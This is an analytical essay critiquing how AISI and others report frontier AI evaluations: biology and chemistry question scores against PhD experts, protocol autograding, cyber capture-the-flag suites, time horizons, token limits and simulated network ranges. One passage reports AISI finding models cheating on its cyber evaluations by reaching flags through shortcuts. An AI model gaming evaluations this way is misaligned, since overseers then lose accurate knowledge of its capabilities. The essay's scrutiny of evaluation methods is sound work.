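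It is less clear that the plans were bad. Pencharz and colleagues ask whether naming the vector makes success meaningfully more likely, and whether a human expert could be expected to name it in reply to such a general request. The testers can delete the requirement if the experts think the name unnecessary, or state in the rubric that a generic vector is wrong if the experts think it essential. Either change would bring the autograder closer to the experts, but the two would change the scores in opposite directions.

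Pencharz and colleagues found that autograder scores correlated strongly with expert marks after several rounds of revision, but little of that work carried over to new tasks. The autograder also marked down valid methods that the rubric did not include, occasionally credited plans with information they did not contain, and could not check facts. The feasibility threshold came from a small group of experts.

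### The claim about writing protocols

In the list of milestones at the front of the Trends Report, AISI states that models now outperform PhD-level experts on open-ended questions, protocol writing and troubleshooting. AISI gives expert scores for the questions and troubleshooting, but not for protocol writing.

A year earlier, there seems to have been no such score. Pencharz and colleagues listed the lack of an expert baseline as a limitation of long-form tasks, because without one the testers could not tell how hard a task was or whether a model was more helpful than a human expert. The main chart on protocols in AISI's Trends Report shows only rubric scores, with 5 as the threshold. In the accompanying text, AISI compares models with experts on speed, reporting that a model writes a protocol in seconds and an expert takes several hours.

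A smaller chart at the front of the AISI report has a line labelled "Expert baseline" for one task each in bacteriology, virology and chemistry. AISI does not explain where the line comes from. The vertical axis runs from −4 to 6, and no model can score more than 100% below an expert, so the values cannot be fractions of an expert's score. They are probably rubric points above or below the line.

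Experts may have written protocols whose scores AISI has not published. The line could also be a reference point that nobody measured, such as the feasibility threshold. Subtracting 5 from scores of 1 to 10 gives values from −4 to 5, which would fit the axis. Subtracting a real expert score of about 5 would fit it equally well.

AISI also built a test of troubleshooting from images on top of its long-form tasks. Experts scored 42%, 48% and 64% on its three parts. These scores are not the missing baseline, because people and models answered follow-up questions about pictures, such as whether a dish was contaminated, rather than writing protocols.

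AISI has not published any evidence that experts attempted the protocol tasks, or any score to support the claim that models outperform them. Producing a baseline would not take very much expert time. If ten experts each wrote three protocols, at four hours per protocol, they would need 120 hours, a fifth of what the 2024 questions could have taken.

From late 2024 the best models wrote protocols that the autograder rated feasible, and AISI confirmed in a laboratory that selected protocols worked. The laboratory tests are better evidence than a second opinion on the marking because they check the protocols themselves. AISI does not say how many protocols it tried, how it chose them or whether any failed, so the tests do not show how often a score of 5 or more is right.

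An expert's score on the same rubric is hard to predict. Specialists might do very well, since other specialists wrote the requirements. They might also score below 5 if they left out details that colleagues would take for granted, such as the name of a vector. A model could then outscore them by including more of those details.

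## What it means to score 60% above the experts

AISI has published specialists' scores for its question tests but not for its protocol tasks. Readers can use these scores to work out the best models' scores, and to see how much the size of the reported lead depends on how AISI expresses it.

### When models passed the experts

In 2022, models scored about 40% lower than specialists on AISI's biology questions. AISI first saw a model beat the specialists on biology in early 2024 and on chemistry in the third quarter of that year. In mid-2024, a model also first beat them on troubleshooting questions, which ask for advice on common problems in experimental work. These questions are part of the biology and chemistry tests, so the troubleshooting result is not fully separate evidence that models had overtaken the specialists.

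Models took longer to catch up with experts on questions that include images, which AISI based on problems that beginners meet when following a protocol. Until shortly before the Trends Report, models answered these questions far worse than a PhD student in a relevant laboratory would. In the second quarter of 2025, a model beat the experts on two of the three image tasks.

### Converting the lead into marks

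AISI gives the biology lead as "+0.6 relative" to the experts. It prints no formula beside the result, but its charts set the experts' score at 1.0 and plot each model as a multiple of it, which implies:

relative score = (model's score − experts' score) / experts' score

Without the charts, someone could read the figure as 60 percentage points, which would put the best model at 98%. The chart rules this out, because 98% would be 2.6 times the experts' score and the axis ends at 1.8. The number is also easy to misread because 0.6 on the chart means 40% below the experts, while "+0.6" in the text means 60% above them.

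The experts scored 38% on the biology questions, so a model 60% above them scores about 61%. The 2022 models scored 40% below the experts, or about 23%. On biology troubleshooting, the experts scored 44% and the best models scored almost 90% higher, or about 84%.

| Test | Experts' score | Best model's lead, as AISI states it | Model's score this implies | Lead of a model with full marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
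| Biology questions | 38% | 60% | 61% | 163% |
| Chemistry questions | 48% | Smaller than in biology | Not stated | 108% |
| Biology troubleshooting | 44% | Almost 90% | About 84% | 127% |
| Chemistry troubleshooting | 38% | Not stated | Not stated | 163% |
| Image task A | 42% | Not stated | Not stated | 138% |
| Image task B | 48% | Not stated | Not stated | 108% |
| Image task C | 64% | Not stated | Not stated | 56% |

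A model that AISI describes as well beyond PhD level still loses nearly two in five marks on biology. The experts lose more than three in five because AISI deliberately made the questions difficult.

The relative lead depends heavily on how hard people found the questions. On the image task, where experts scored 64%, a perfect score would be only 56% higher, so a 60% lead is impossible. The best model led by 23 percentage points on the biology questions, and the same gap on the image task would be a relative lead of 36%.

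Changing the mix of questions has the same effect. If experts answered 38 of 100 questions correctly on a biology test and the model answered 61, the model's relative lead would be about 60%. Adding 50 easy questions that everyone answered correctly would raise the experts' score to 59% and the model's to 74%, cutting the lead to 26%, even though the model would still have answered 23 more questions correctly. Adding 50 questions that nobody could answer would leave the relative lead at about 60% but shrink the gap in percentage points from 23 to 15. Both measures depend on the mix of questions, which is a good reason to give the raw scores of both the experts and the model. AISI gives the experts' raw scores, but few readers will use them to calculate the model's.

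A low expert baseline can greatly increase a model's relative lead, as results on SecureBio's virology test show. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), SecureBio found that this model got 57.8% of the questions right, leaving out those it refused to answer. The virologists had averaged 22.1%. By AISI's formula, the model is 162% ahead of them, although its raw score is slightly lower than the 61% that AISI reported as a 60% lead. Much of the difference between the two leads comes from the virologists' low score, so the leads alone don't show that models are nearly three times as far ahead in virology as in biology generally.

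The difference between AISI's two headline figures is more substantial. The models led the experts by about 40 percentage points on biology troubleshooting and 23 on the whole biology test. A low baseline cannot explain the larger lead on troubleshooting, because the experts did better there than on the whole test. On troubleshooting, the best models lost fewer than a third as many marks as the experts did.

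### What the averages and error bars leave out

Troubleshooting is the only topic in the biology and chemistry tests for which AISI reports separate results. Those results imply that the models' lead over the experts was much smaller on the other biology questions.

AISI does not state how many of the biology questions are about troubleshooting. If they make up a third of the test and every question counts equally, a model that scored 84% on them could have scored at most 49% on the rest, because the best overall score was 61%. The experts would have scored 35% on the rest, so the model's lead there would be at most 41%, compared with almost 90% on troubleshooting. If troubleshooting made up half the test, the lead on the other half would be at most 19%. Both calculations assume that AISI ran the same models on both sets of questions.

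AISI also found weaknesses outside the question tests when it asked models to design plasmids, small loops of DNA that biologists use in genetic engineering. The best models retrieved the right sequences from an online database every time if told which to look for, but models still struggled to complete a whole design. For example, they put the pieces in the wrong order. AISI gives no expert score for this task, so the results don't affect any of the reported leads.

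AISI bases the error bars on a model's score on the standard error, which it calculates from how much the model's success rate over repeated attempts varies between questions. With more than 280 questions and an average success rate of 61%, the standard error is at most about three percentage points. It describes how much the score might change if AISI had written a different set of similar questions.

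The 60% figure leaves out any uncertainty about the experts' average. If a different panel of specialists had averaged 33% on the biology questions, the same model would be 84% ahead, and if they had averaged 43%, it would be 41% ahead. A five-point error in the baseline therefore changes the headline figure by around 20 points in either direction, far more than the error bars suggest. The lead would disappear only if the panel had averaged 61%, 23 points higher than AISI measured. Chance differences between panels are unlikely to be that large, so it is safe to conclude that the best model beat specialists of this kind on these questions, but the size of its lead is much less certain.

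AISI has also given two different baselines for the biology test. In its post on the five key findings, AISI writes that biology PhD holders average 40–50%, but the caption of the chart below gives 38%. The discrepancy probably comes from the Trends Report, where AISI uses 40–50% as a rounded range for both tests together, based on scores of 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. AISI seems to have applied this range to biology alone in the post. A reader who took 45% as the baseline and raised it by 60% would put the best model at 72%, when the correct figure is 61%.

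### A test on which models trailed the experts

Two months after the Trends Report, OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) gave newer scores on ProtocolQA that seem to contradict AISI's finding on troubleshooting. o3 had trailed the experts on this test, which OpenAI made by turning 108 multiple-choice questions from the research organisation FutureHouse into open-ended ones. Each question puts a serious error into a published laboratory protocol, describes what happened when someone followed the faulty version, and asks how to fix it.

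OpenAI states that every model it compared, including GPT-5.3-Codex, scored below both the median scientist (42%) and the experts' consensus (54%). A score of 43.8% has also been reported for GPT-5.3-Codex, but that is above the median scientist and so conflicts with OpenAI's statement. On AISI's scale, all these models would have a relative score below zero, whereas the best models AISI tested were almost 90% above the experts.

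Results for later models were mixed. In April 2026, OpenAI reported that all the models it compared, now including GPT-5.5, were still below the consensus. It no longer stated that they were below the median scientist, so some may have scored between 42% and 54%. SecureBio tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 on its own knowledge tests and found that it exceeded all the expert scores. In June, OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) reported that its model for life-science research did at least as well as GPT-5.5 on ProtocolQA, but it left the expert baseline out of its description of the test.

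The choice of baseline explains little of the difference between the two organisations' results. OpenAI emphasises the consensus of its scientists, while AISI uses its experts' average. But in February the models were also below OpenAI's median scientist, who scored 42%, close to the 44% that AISI's experts scored on biology troubleshooting. People found the two tests about equally hard, while the best models scored about 84% on AISI's and under 42% on OpenAI's.

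Several other explanations fail. GPT-5.3-Codex came out after the models in the Trends Report, so the OpenAI models were not all older. OpenAI found that models refused, or gave only a safe partial answer, in fewer than 4% of cases on this test. Seeing the published protocols or the original questions in training would have raised the models' scores rather than lowered them. With 108 questions, chance might move a score by five or ten points, but not by 40.

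The conditions may have made some difference. OpenAI ran GPT-5.3-Codex without web access so that it could not look up the answers. AISI's tuned prompts probably raised its models' scores, although OpenAI also tries different prompts where it thinks they will help.

The most plausible explanation is that the two tests ask different kinds of question. In ProtocolQA, the model has to find one planted mistake in a written procedure, and other sensible advice does not count. AISI's marking guidance can list several acceptable answers and gives partial credit, which suits a model that knows many common reasons why experiments fail. The experts were marked the same way, but they may know fewer of these reasons. Nobody outside AISI can check this, because the questions are secret. OpenAI's reporting also has gaps. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* found that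 OpenAI's report on an earlier model, o3, fully or partly met 11 of the 20 reporting criteria that applied to ProtocolQA.

OpenAI has another troubleshooting test on which a model clearly beat the experts. For TroubleshootingBench, scientists with PhDs wrote out 52 protocols that they had used themselves and that are not available online. They wrote three questions about each, introducing realistic mistakes. Twelve other scientists set the baseline, and OpenAI's threshold is their 80th percentile score, 36.4%, which only two or three of them beat. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 48.4%, or 63.5% after adjusting for refusals. OpenAI thinks models may soon score too well for the test to distinguish between them, and is considering dropping it.

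Relative to experts, models did worse on published protocols than on private ones, even though they have probably read the published ones. An important reason is that the experts found the private protocols much harder. A score of 48% is well above OpenAI's threshold on TroubleshootingBench but would be below the experts' consensus on ProtocolQA. The results are therefore compatible, but they are evidence against a general claim that models are better than experts at troubleshooting. The best models beat individual specialists on AISI's questions and on OpenAI's private protocols, but as late as April 2026 they had not matched a group of specialists at finding planted errors in published protocols.

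### How the claim changed in public

AISI words its claim most carefully in the title of its main chart, where it specifies that models "continue to surpass PhD-level experts" on its question-answer tests. The caption gives the experts' scores.

AISI is less careful elsewhere in the Trends Report. In the list of milestones, it calls the skill it tested "lab-based troubleshooting", although the AI systems and the experts only answered written questions. In the main text, AISI writes that the best systems' scores are almost 90% higher than the experts', but in the executive summary it writes that the systems are "up to 90% better than human experts" at providing support for experiments. The scores don't measure how useful the advice is to someone in a laboratory, who has to understand it and carry it out. The title of the chart on image tasks also refers to "PhD-level troubleshooting advice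 from images", and AISI explains only in a note inside the chart that the model beat the experts on two types of task.

In a heading in its post on the five key findings, AISI wrote that models have "far surpassed PhD-level expertise in chemistry and biology", without mentioning a test. This claim is broader than the evidence, which comes from written tests.

The UK government's press release was more precise, describing systems as "outperforming PhD-level researchers on scientific knowledge tests", though it called AISI's "PhD holders or equivalent professionals" researchers. The government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), which promises to "cut through hype and misinformation", does not mention the comparison with PhD holders.

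Much of the coverage relied on these summaries. On the news site Digit, Greenberg repeated passages of the press release almost word for word. techUK, the technology industry's trade body, told members in *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* that systems now match or surpass "human expert performance" in several areas, in a sentence that doesn't mention tests. The broadest claim is in the title of Hyperight's *AI Security Institute Reveals Most Advanced AI Now Surpasses PhD Experts*. The article limits the claim to knowledge tests in chemistry and biology, but many people will have seen only the title.

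The journalists are not to blame for most of this, since AISI's own heading was about as broad as Hyperight's. An accurate version would have been short enough for a summary: "The best models score higher than PhD-level specialists on our written biology and chemistry questions."

AISI's phrasing could also mislead careful readers. *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a summary for clients by the law firm CMS, names the type of test and what it covers, then states that models outperform PhD-level baselines in biology "and are fast catching up in chemistry". CMS took this almost directly from AISI, which seems to have meant that the models' lead over experts in chemistry was catching up with their lead in biology. A client would reasonably conclude that chemists with PhDs were still ahead, though a model had first beaten them on AISI's test more than a year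 earlier.

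## Cyber tasks measured by human experience and human time

For its cyber security results, AISI reports how many tasks of a given difficulty a model completes and how long a task it can manage. It expresses difficulty in years of professional experience and length in hours of an expert's work. The results contain no expert score, and a model can do better on either measure without anyone having competed against it.

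### Four levels of experience

The tasks come from what AISI calls its narrow cyber suite. In each one, the model must find a weakness in a target system and use it to retrieve a hidden piece of text, called a flag. Hackers have long competed in such exercises, which are known as "capture the flag". AISI's versions test skills such as web exploitation, cryptography and reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its source code. They are much easier to mark than written answers, because a model either produces the right flag or doesn't.

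The suite has 96 tasks across the four difficulty levels. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) gives the number of tasks at each level for a subset of 70.

| Level | Experience a person would need | People AISI has in mind | Tasks in the subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | Technical background, little or no security knowledge | Data analysts, engineers | 18 |
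| Apprentice | 1–3 years in security | Less skilled hackers for hire, opportunistic criminals | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3–10 years, or a specialism in one area | Ransomware developers, analysts who monitor networks for attacks | 19 |
| Expert | At least 10 years | Veterans with deep knowledge of several areas of attack and defence | 8 |

AISI has not explained who decides which level a task belongs to, or whether people at each level have tried the tasks as a check. The Trends Report also defines apprentice level in two ways, as one to three years of experience in the glossary and as less than one year in the list of milestones at the front. Someone who read only the milestones would think models had started from a lower point than they did.

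### Why an expert-level task is not an expert baseline

In April 2026 a model succeeded in 73% of its attempts at expert-level tasks, which typically require ten years of experience. AISI has not published how often people with that experience solve these tasks, and most such people may fail a given task. The model's result would be modest if they solved nearly all of the tasks and remarkable if they solved a third.

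AISI describes an expert as having deep knowledge of several areas of security, but each narrow task tests specific skills in isolation, so the expert-level label implies a broader range of skills than the task requires. A practitioner with five years in one specialism might well solve an expert-level task in that specialism and fail those in every other. A model that solves one such task has therefore matched only part of an expert's ability.

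AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) notes that AI struggles with some tasks that people do quickly, and easily completes others that people find hard. A task might require ten years of experience from a person because it depends on obscure facts that professionals encounter only occasionally, while a model may have read about all of them in training.

Some evidence suggests that people need experience to complete hard exercises of this kind. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes research in which novices and technical users, some with a background in security, found the harder exercises very difficult, even with eight hours and chatbots from August 2025. But the failures of inexperienced people don't show how often experienced people succeed.

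### From under 9% to 73%

In late 2023, the best models succeeded in fewer than 9% of attempts at apprentice-level tasks. By the time of the Trends Report, they succeeded in half. No model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025. A year later, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) reported a 73% success rate for that Anthropic model on expert-level tasks.

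The first and last figures in this series come from different set-ups, so the two percentages are not directly comparable. AISI ran the apprentice tasks with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt and the expert tasks with a limit of 50 million. It also averaged ten attempts per task for older models and five for newer ones. Capability still clearly increased, since the later models were solving much harder tasks.

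The expert figure may also depend on very few tasks. If AISI calculated it from the eight expert tasks in its 70-task subset, the standard error could be as high as 16 percentage points, and a different set of eight could easily have produced 60% or 85%. The full suite may contain more expert tasks, which would make the figure more precise.

Models with downloadable weights have followed a few months behind. In July 2026, AISI found that GLM-5.2, the strongest of them at the time, performed about as well at all four levels as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both released four months earlier. That month, AISI also reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Cheating could inflate success rates, because a model that gets a flag through a shortcut hasn't shown that it has the skill the level represents. By December, AISI's newest results came from a much harder simulated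 network, which two OpenAI models solved in every completed run.

### How to calculate a time horizon

The scale of human experience has only four levels. Time horizons use a continuous scale, the time a human expert would need to complete each task. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in expert time, that the model completes with a stated probability. The time the model takes does not affect this measure.

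METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, published the first time-horizon chart in March 2025, for software tasks. Its method has three steps. Researchers give each task a human time, run each model on each task several times, and fit a curve that relates a model's chance of success to the task's human time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, give the curve as:

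log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

Here p is the model's chance of completing a task with human time t, and the logarithm on the left is the natural one. α is larger for more capable models, and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Rearranging the equation gives the horizon for any chosen probability q:

t = 2^((α − log(q / (1 − q))) / β)

Suppose α = 4.16 and β = 0.693, with t in minutes. With this β, the odds of success halve each time the task length doubles.

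| Human time | Odds of success | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 8 minutes | 8 to 1 | 89% |
| 16 minutes | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 32 minutes | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 64 minutes | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 128 minutes | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| 256 minutes | 1 to 4 | 20% |

This imaginary model has a 50% time horizon of 64 minutes and an 80% time horizon of 16 minutes. The choice of probability matters when comparing AISI's publications. The Trends Report used 50% and reported horizons of over an hour by mid-2025. In May 2026 AISI used 80%, and gave the example that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take experts 16 minutes. A single curve can produce both figures, so the lower one does not by itself mean that models had become worse.

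AISI has not published the equation it fits. In the Trends Report, AISI credits the method to METR, which suggests it uses the logistic curve above. In May 2026, AISI said only that it measures success rates across all the narrow tasks and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. The missing details can affect the results. METR's original version fits a separate β for each model, while a later variant uses one β for all of them. Nguyen and Fithian compared the two on METR's data for 228 tasks and 26 models, and the shared β predicted results better on 11 of 12 measures.

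The exact shape of the curve seems to matter less for ranking models. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied METR's curve and a different one, in which success decays exponentially with human time, to the same mathematical problems. The two curves ranked the models very similarly and gave horizons of similar magnitude. According to the paper, however, horizons depend on the human baseline and the type of task, and are not fixed properties of the model.

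But equal jumps in a time horizon may not represent equal progress. When Nguyen and Fithian let the data determine how difficulty rises with human time, they found that software tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. If AISI's hacking tasks behave the same way, some of the early doublings in its trend took relatively little progress.

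### Where the human times come from

AISI timed human experts on over a third of the narrow tasks. For the rest it uses experts' estimates, which it acknowledges may be too high or too low. METR relies much less on estimates, using them for only 29% of its tasks. It typically had about four engineers attempt each task and took the geometric mean of the successful times, which limits the influence of one slow attempt. If four engineers took one, one, two and eight hours, the geometric mean would be two hours, while the ordinary average would be three.

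In the Trends Report, AISI described the times used in its cyber chart only as expert estimates. It may have added the timed attempts later, in which case its earlier and later trends use different human data as well as different models.

Human timing data is most limited for the longest tasks. Only six tasks have human times of eight hours or more, the longest is 12 hours, and AISI has only a few human timings for these six. This is understandable, since four experts attempting a 12-hour task would need 48 hours between them. But as models improve, their measured horizons increasingly depend on these tasks.

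The timed attempts could also provide the expert score that AISI's cyber results lack. Experts may fail the tasks they attempt, so the share who succeed is a measured baseline. AISI has published neither that share nor the number of experts it timed. Publishing both would reveal nothing about the tasks and would let readers compare a model's success rate with that of professionals on over a third of the suite.

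### Doubling times

To measure the speed of progress, AISI fits an exponential curve to the horizons of the most capable models at each date. In November 2025, AISI estimated that these horizons double every eight months, or grow by a factor of 2.8 in a year. The estimate was the same for the 50% and 80% horizons. This is expected if β is similar for all models, because the 80% horizon is then roughly the same fraction of the 50% horizon for each model.

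In February 2026, AISI estimated that the 80% horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, a 5.9-fold increase per year. Progress had probably sped up, but the estimates also cover different periods. The later one starts when reasoning models appeared (models that work through a problem step by step before answering), while the chart in the Trends Report goes back to early 2023. Including the slower early years makes the doubling time longer.

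AISI recalculated the February doubling time leaving out one model at a time, to test whether any single model was responsible for the result, and it stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's software results since late 2024, which is independent evidence of a similar pace in a related skill.

Two models then went well beyond both trends. With the 2.5-million-token limit, Claude Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks on every attempt. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the limit. Going from a 16-minute horizon to an eight-hour one takes 4.9 doublings, or about 23 months at the February rate, whereas Mythos Preview appeared about six months after Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 was not the leading model on hacking, so the frontier advanced less than this comparison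 suggests, but the advance was still far above the trend.

AISI wrote in May 2026 that it could not tell whether this was a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend. The narrow suite can't settle the question because it can no longer measure the best models' time horizons. A time horizon is the task length at which a model starts to fail, and these models fail almost none of the tasks AISI can give them. Curves that drop at 20 hours and at 20 days would fit the data almost equally well. AISI had posted no newer estimate by late October, and METR's own series ended with Claude Mythos in May.

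### What wrong human times would do to the trend

AISI estimates the uncertainty in each time horizon by repeating the calculation 1,000 times on random resamples of the tasks and attempts. This accounts for chance in the choice of tasks and in the model's performance, but it treats every human time as correct. Mistakes in those times may matter, depending on their pattern.

If every human time were twice as long as it should be, every horizon would be too. An earlier model with a reported horizon of 16 minutes would really have a horizon of eight, and a later model with a reported 64 would really have 32. The later horizon would still be four times the earlier one, so the doubling time would be unchanged. The same is true for any constant factor, because it adds the same amount to log₂(t) for every task. AISI's trend is therefore less vulnerable to this kind of error than its individual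 horizons are.

Errors that grow with the length of the task do change the trend. Suppose, for example, that the estimates are right for ten-minute tasks but increasingly too high for longer ones, so that true time grows as the 0.8 power of estimated time. A task estimated at eight hours would then take about 3 hours 40 minutes. Each time the reported horizon doubled, the true horizon would grow by only 2^0.8, or 1.74 times, so the true doubling time would be 4.7 / 0.8 = 5.9 months. If the estimates were too low for long tasks and the power were 1.2, the true doubling time would be 3.9 months. Both powers are illustrative, because AISI has not published a comparison of its experts' estimates with its timings.

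Random errors can have the same effect, even if the estimates are right on average. The tasks with the longest listed times will include more than their share of overestimates, which makes strong models that solve them look better than they are, and the tasks with the shortest listed times will include more underestimates, which makes weak models look worse. The trend then appears too steep. If the true times have a bell-shaped spread on the logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of 2.5 doublings, and the estimates are typically wrong by a factor of 2.4 in either direction, the reported doubling time would again be 4.7 months when the true one was 5.9. Errors of that size seem quite possible for tasks that nobody has timed.

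Mistakes limited to the six longest tasks would mostly affect the newest models. If those tasks took four hours rather than eight or more, the horizons of older models would barely change and the jump in spring 2026 would be smaller. Correcting any of these errors is unlikely to show that progress is slow, but they make the difference between 4.7 months and six too small to base a policy on.

### The effect of the token limit

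A model working on a long task keeps reading and writing text until it finds the flag, gives up or reaches its token limit. When AISI estimates time horizons, it limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare new models with old ones. AISI says this limit understates what the newest models can do.

For years the token limit made little difference, because models that got stuck tended to stay stuck. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (2026), a study with the security company Irregular, found that models released from about November 2025 could make productive use of token limits 10 to 50 times larger than usual. When AISI raised the limit from 10 million tokens to 50 million, models solved about 8% of its tasks that they had not solved at the lower limit.

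Each doubling of the token limit raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million, a gain of a little over five points for each of the 4.6 doublings.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) extended the argument beyond hacking. The technology news site The Decoder reported in *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do* that success rates in the study rose by up to 25% across seven benchmarks. The number of tokens a model needed also grew with the time a human expert would take.

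This last finding means that a fixed token limit restricts models most on the longest tasks. A model might be able to do a task that takes an expert ten hours, but run out of tokens halfway through. A horizon measured under a fixed limit therefore depends partly on how efficiently the model uses tokens, and a new model can extend it by solving the same tasks with fewer tokens. Better software around the model has a similar effect. In the Trends Report, AISI described an improved set of tools and instructions that reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens the standard set-up needed.

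Newer models gain more than older ones from extra tokens, so a higher token limit would probably make the trend steeper. AISI can't remove the limit, though, because the best models would then succeed too often for it to calculate a horizon.

An allowance of 2.5 million tokens is very small for a comparison with people. In July 2026, AISI put the cost of a 100-million-token run with Claude Opus 4.6 at roughly $85, so 2.5 million tokens would cost about $2. A professional who spends a working day on the same task costs hundreds of dollars, and an attacker who wanted the result would have no reason to stop at $2. The limit seems to matter less for comparing models with each other. When AISI repeated its comparison of open and closed models with all 96 tasks and 50 million tokens, each open model still matched the same closed models.

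### A separate estimate with ten professionals

The closest outside check on AISI's trend is *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025), which began as a personal project. Peters applied METR's method to five sets of hacking tasks with human times from half a second to 25 hours. The doubling time was about five months, and the best models had a 50% horizon of only six minutes.

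Many of the human times in that study were weak. Peters later acknowledged relying heavily on AI to help estimate them and running each model only once per task. The study also used first-solve times, which record how long the fastest team in a competition took. For Cybench, a public collection of competition tasks, *BRIDGE* (2026) gives first-solve times from under five minutes to over 24 hours. The fastest team is a much stronger baseline than a typical expert, so using its times makes tasks look shorter and models look weaker. Peters agreed that this could be a significant reason the horizons were so much lower than METR's.

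The work led to Lyptus Research, an Australian non-profit, and to a larger study. In *3 months career transition into AI safety research software engineering*, Peters describes the study as based on work with ten security professionals. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* (2026) reports that, across 291 tasks, the 50% horizon had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024. With a limit of 2 million tokens, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex both had horizons of about three hours.

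| | AISI, February 2026 | Lyptus Research, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time | 4.7 months since late 2024 | 5.7 months since 2024 |
| Chance of success | 80% | 50% |
| Token limit | 2.5 million | 2 million |
| Human times | Timed experts for over a third of tasks, estimates for the rest | Study with ten professionals |
| Data | Private | Public |

The two estimates are close, given that the teams used different tasks and experts, and they support the claim that horizons double in roughly half a year or less. But both could be wrong if the method they share is flawed, for example if human time is a poor measure of difficulty for AI. Ten people is also a small panel for 291 tasks, since attempting each task once would mean about 29 tasks per person. Lyptus has published its data, however, so outsiders can repeat its calculations with different human times, which they can't do with AISI's.

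Lyptus also found that raising the token limit from 2 million to 10 million increased GPT-5.3-Codex's 50% horizon on the same tasks from 3.1 hours to 10.5 hours. That is 1.8 doublings, or about ten months of progress at the recent rate Lyptus estimated.

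## Simulated network attacks with few human timings

By spring 2026 the best models failed almost none of AISI's narrow cyber tasks, each of which tests a single skill. Someone attacking a company has to break into one computer, use what they find there to reach the next, and recover when something goes wrong. AISI tests this longer kind of work with cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model must carry out a whole chain of attack steps by itself. The human baselines for these ranges are weaker than those for the narrow tasks. AISI timed experts on over a third of its narrow tasks, but for its best-known range it only estimates how long a person would need, and it describes its hardest range only as significantly harder than that one.

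### How a cyber range works

Engineers build a range from virtual computers, divide them into subnetworks and set up the services an ordinary company would run. In AISI's early ranges, they also planted weaknesses so that each step opened the way to the next. The model gets a goal and a computer with standard hacking tools, and works without help until it succeeds, gives up or reaches its token limit. Testers count the steps it completed, so they learn something even from a failed attempt.

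Ghanem (2025) explained in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that the competition exercises AISI first used were too simple and unrealistic to test advanced models, and took little account of the monitoring that real defenders do. AISI then had custom ranges built. A brochure from SpecterOps (2026), a US security company, includes AISI's thanks for helping to design and build them.

The Last Ones, the range AISI cites most often, simulates an attack on a company with about 20 computers in four subnetworks. The attacker starts with access to the network and must steal data from a protected internal database. This takes 32 steps, including exploring the network, stealing login details, moving between computers and reverse engineering. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the steps into nine milestones and measures progress by the number a model reaches.

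### The 20-hour estimate

AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete The Last Ones. Neither AISI's April 2026 post on the range nor its July study of open-weight models explains how it arrived at this figure or mentions anyone who has completed the range by hand. Bowley's April 2026 commentary, *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?*, gives AISI's estimate as 14 hours. The gap between the two figures is about half a doubling, or more than two months of progress at the rate AISI measured in February for its narrow tasks.

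Someone who knows the planted route can estimate a human time without watching anyone attack the range, by estimating the time for each step and adding them up. This total is probably too low because it assumes that the attacker always knows what to try next. If each of the 32 steps took half an hour, the total would be 16 hours, but a person who spent another 16 hours on dead ends would need 32 hours. Attacking the range is also quicker than a real attack because there are no defenders, so the attacker doesn't need to slow down to avoid setting off an alarm.

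Timing human experts properly would be feasible. Four experts working for 20 hours each would need 80 hours in total, less than three weeks of one person's time. SpecterOps, which helped to build AISI's ranges, seems able to collect such data, since its *Cyber Ranges for AI* advertises comparisons between models and human completion rates.

The 20-hour estimate does not affect AISI's measured trends. In May 2026, AISI explained that it did not use ranges to calculate time horizons because it had only two, while its narrow suite had many tasks with human times. The estimate mainly gives readers a sense of scale, and a rough figure is good enough for that. It would be a poor basis for claiming that a model works at some multiple of an expert's speed.

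### Results on The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones. In later AISI tests, a newer version of the model also completed Cooling Tower, a range that simulates an attack on industrial equipment. Each attempt had a limit of 100 million tokens, 40 times the limit AISI uses for time horizons.

| Model | Attempts that completed The Last Ones | Average steps completed, out of 32 | Attempts that completed Cooling Tower |
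|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | None | 16 | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | 22 | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | Not stated | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | Not stated | None reported |

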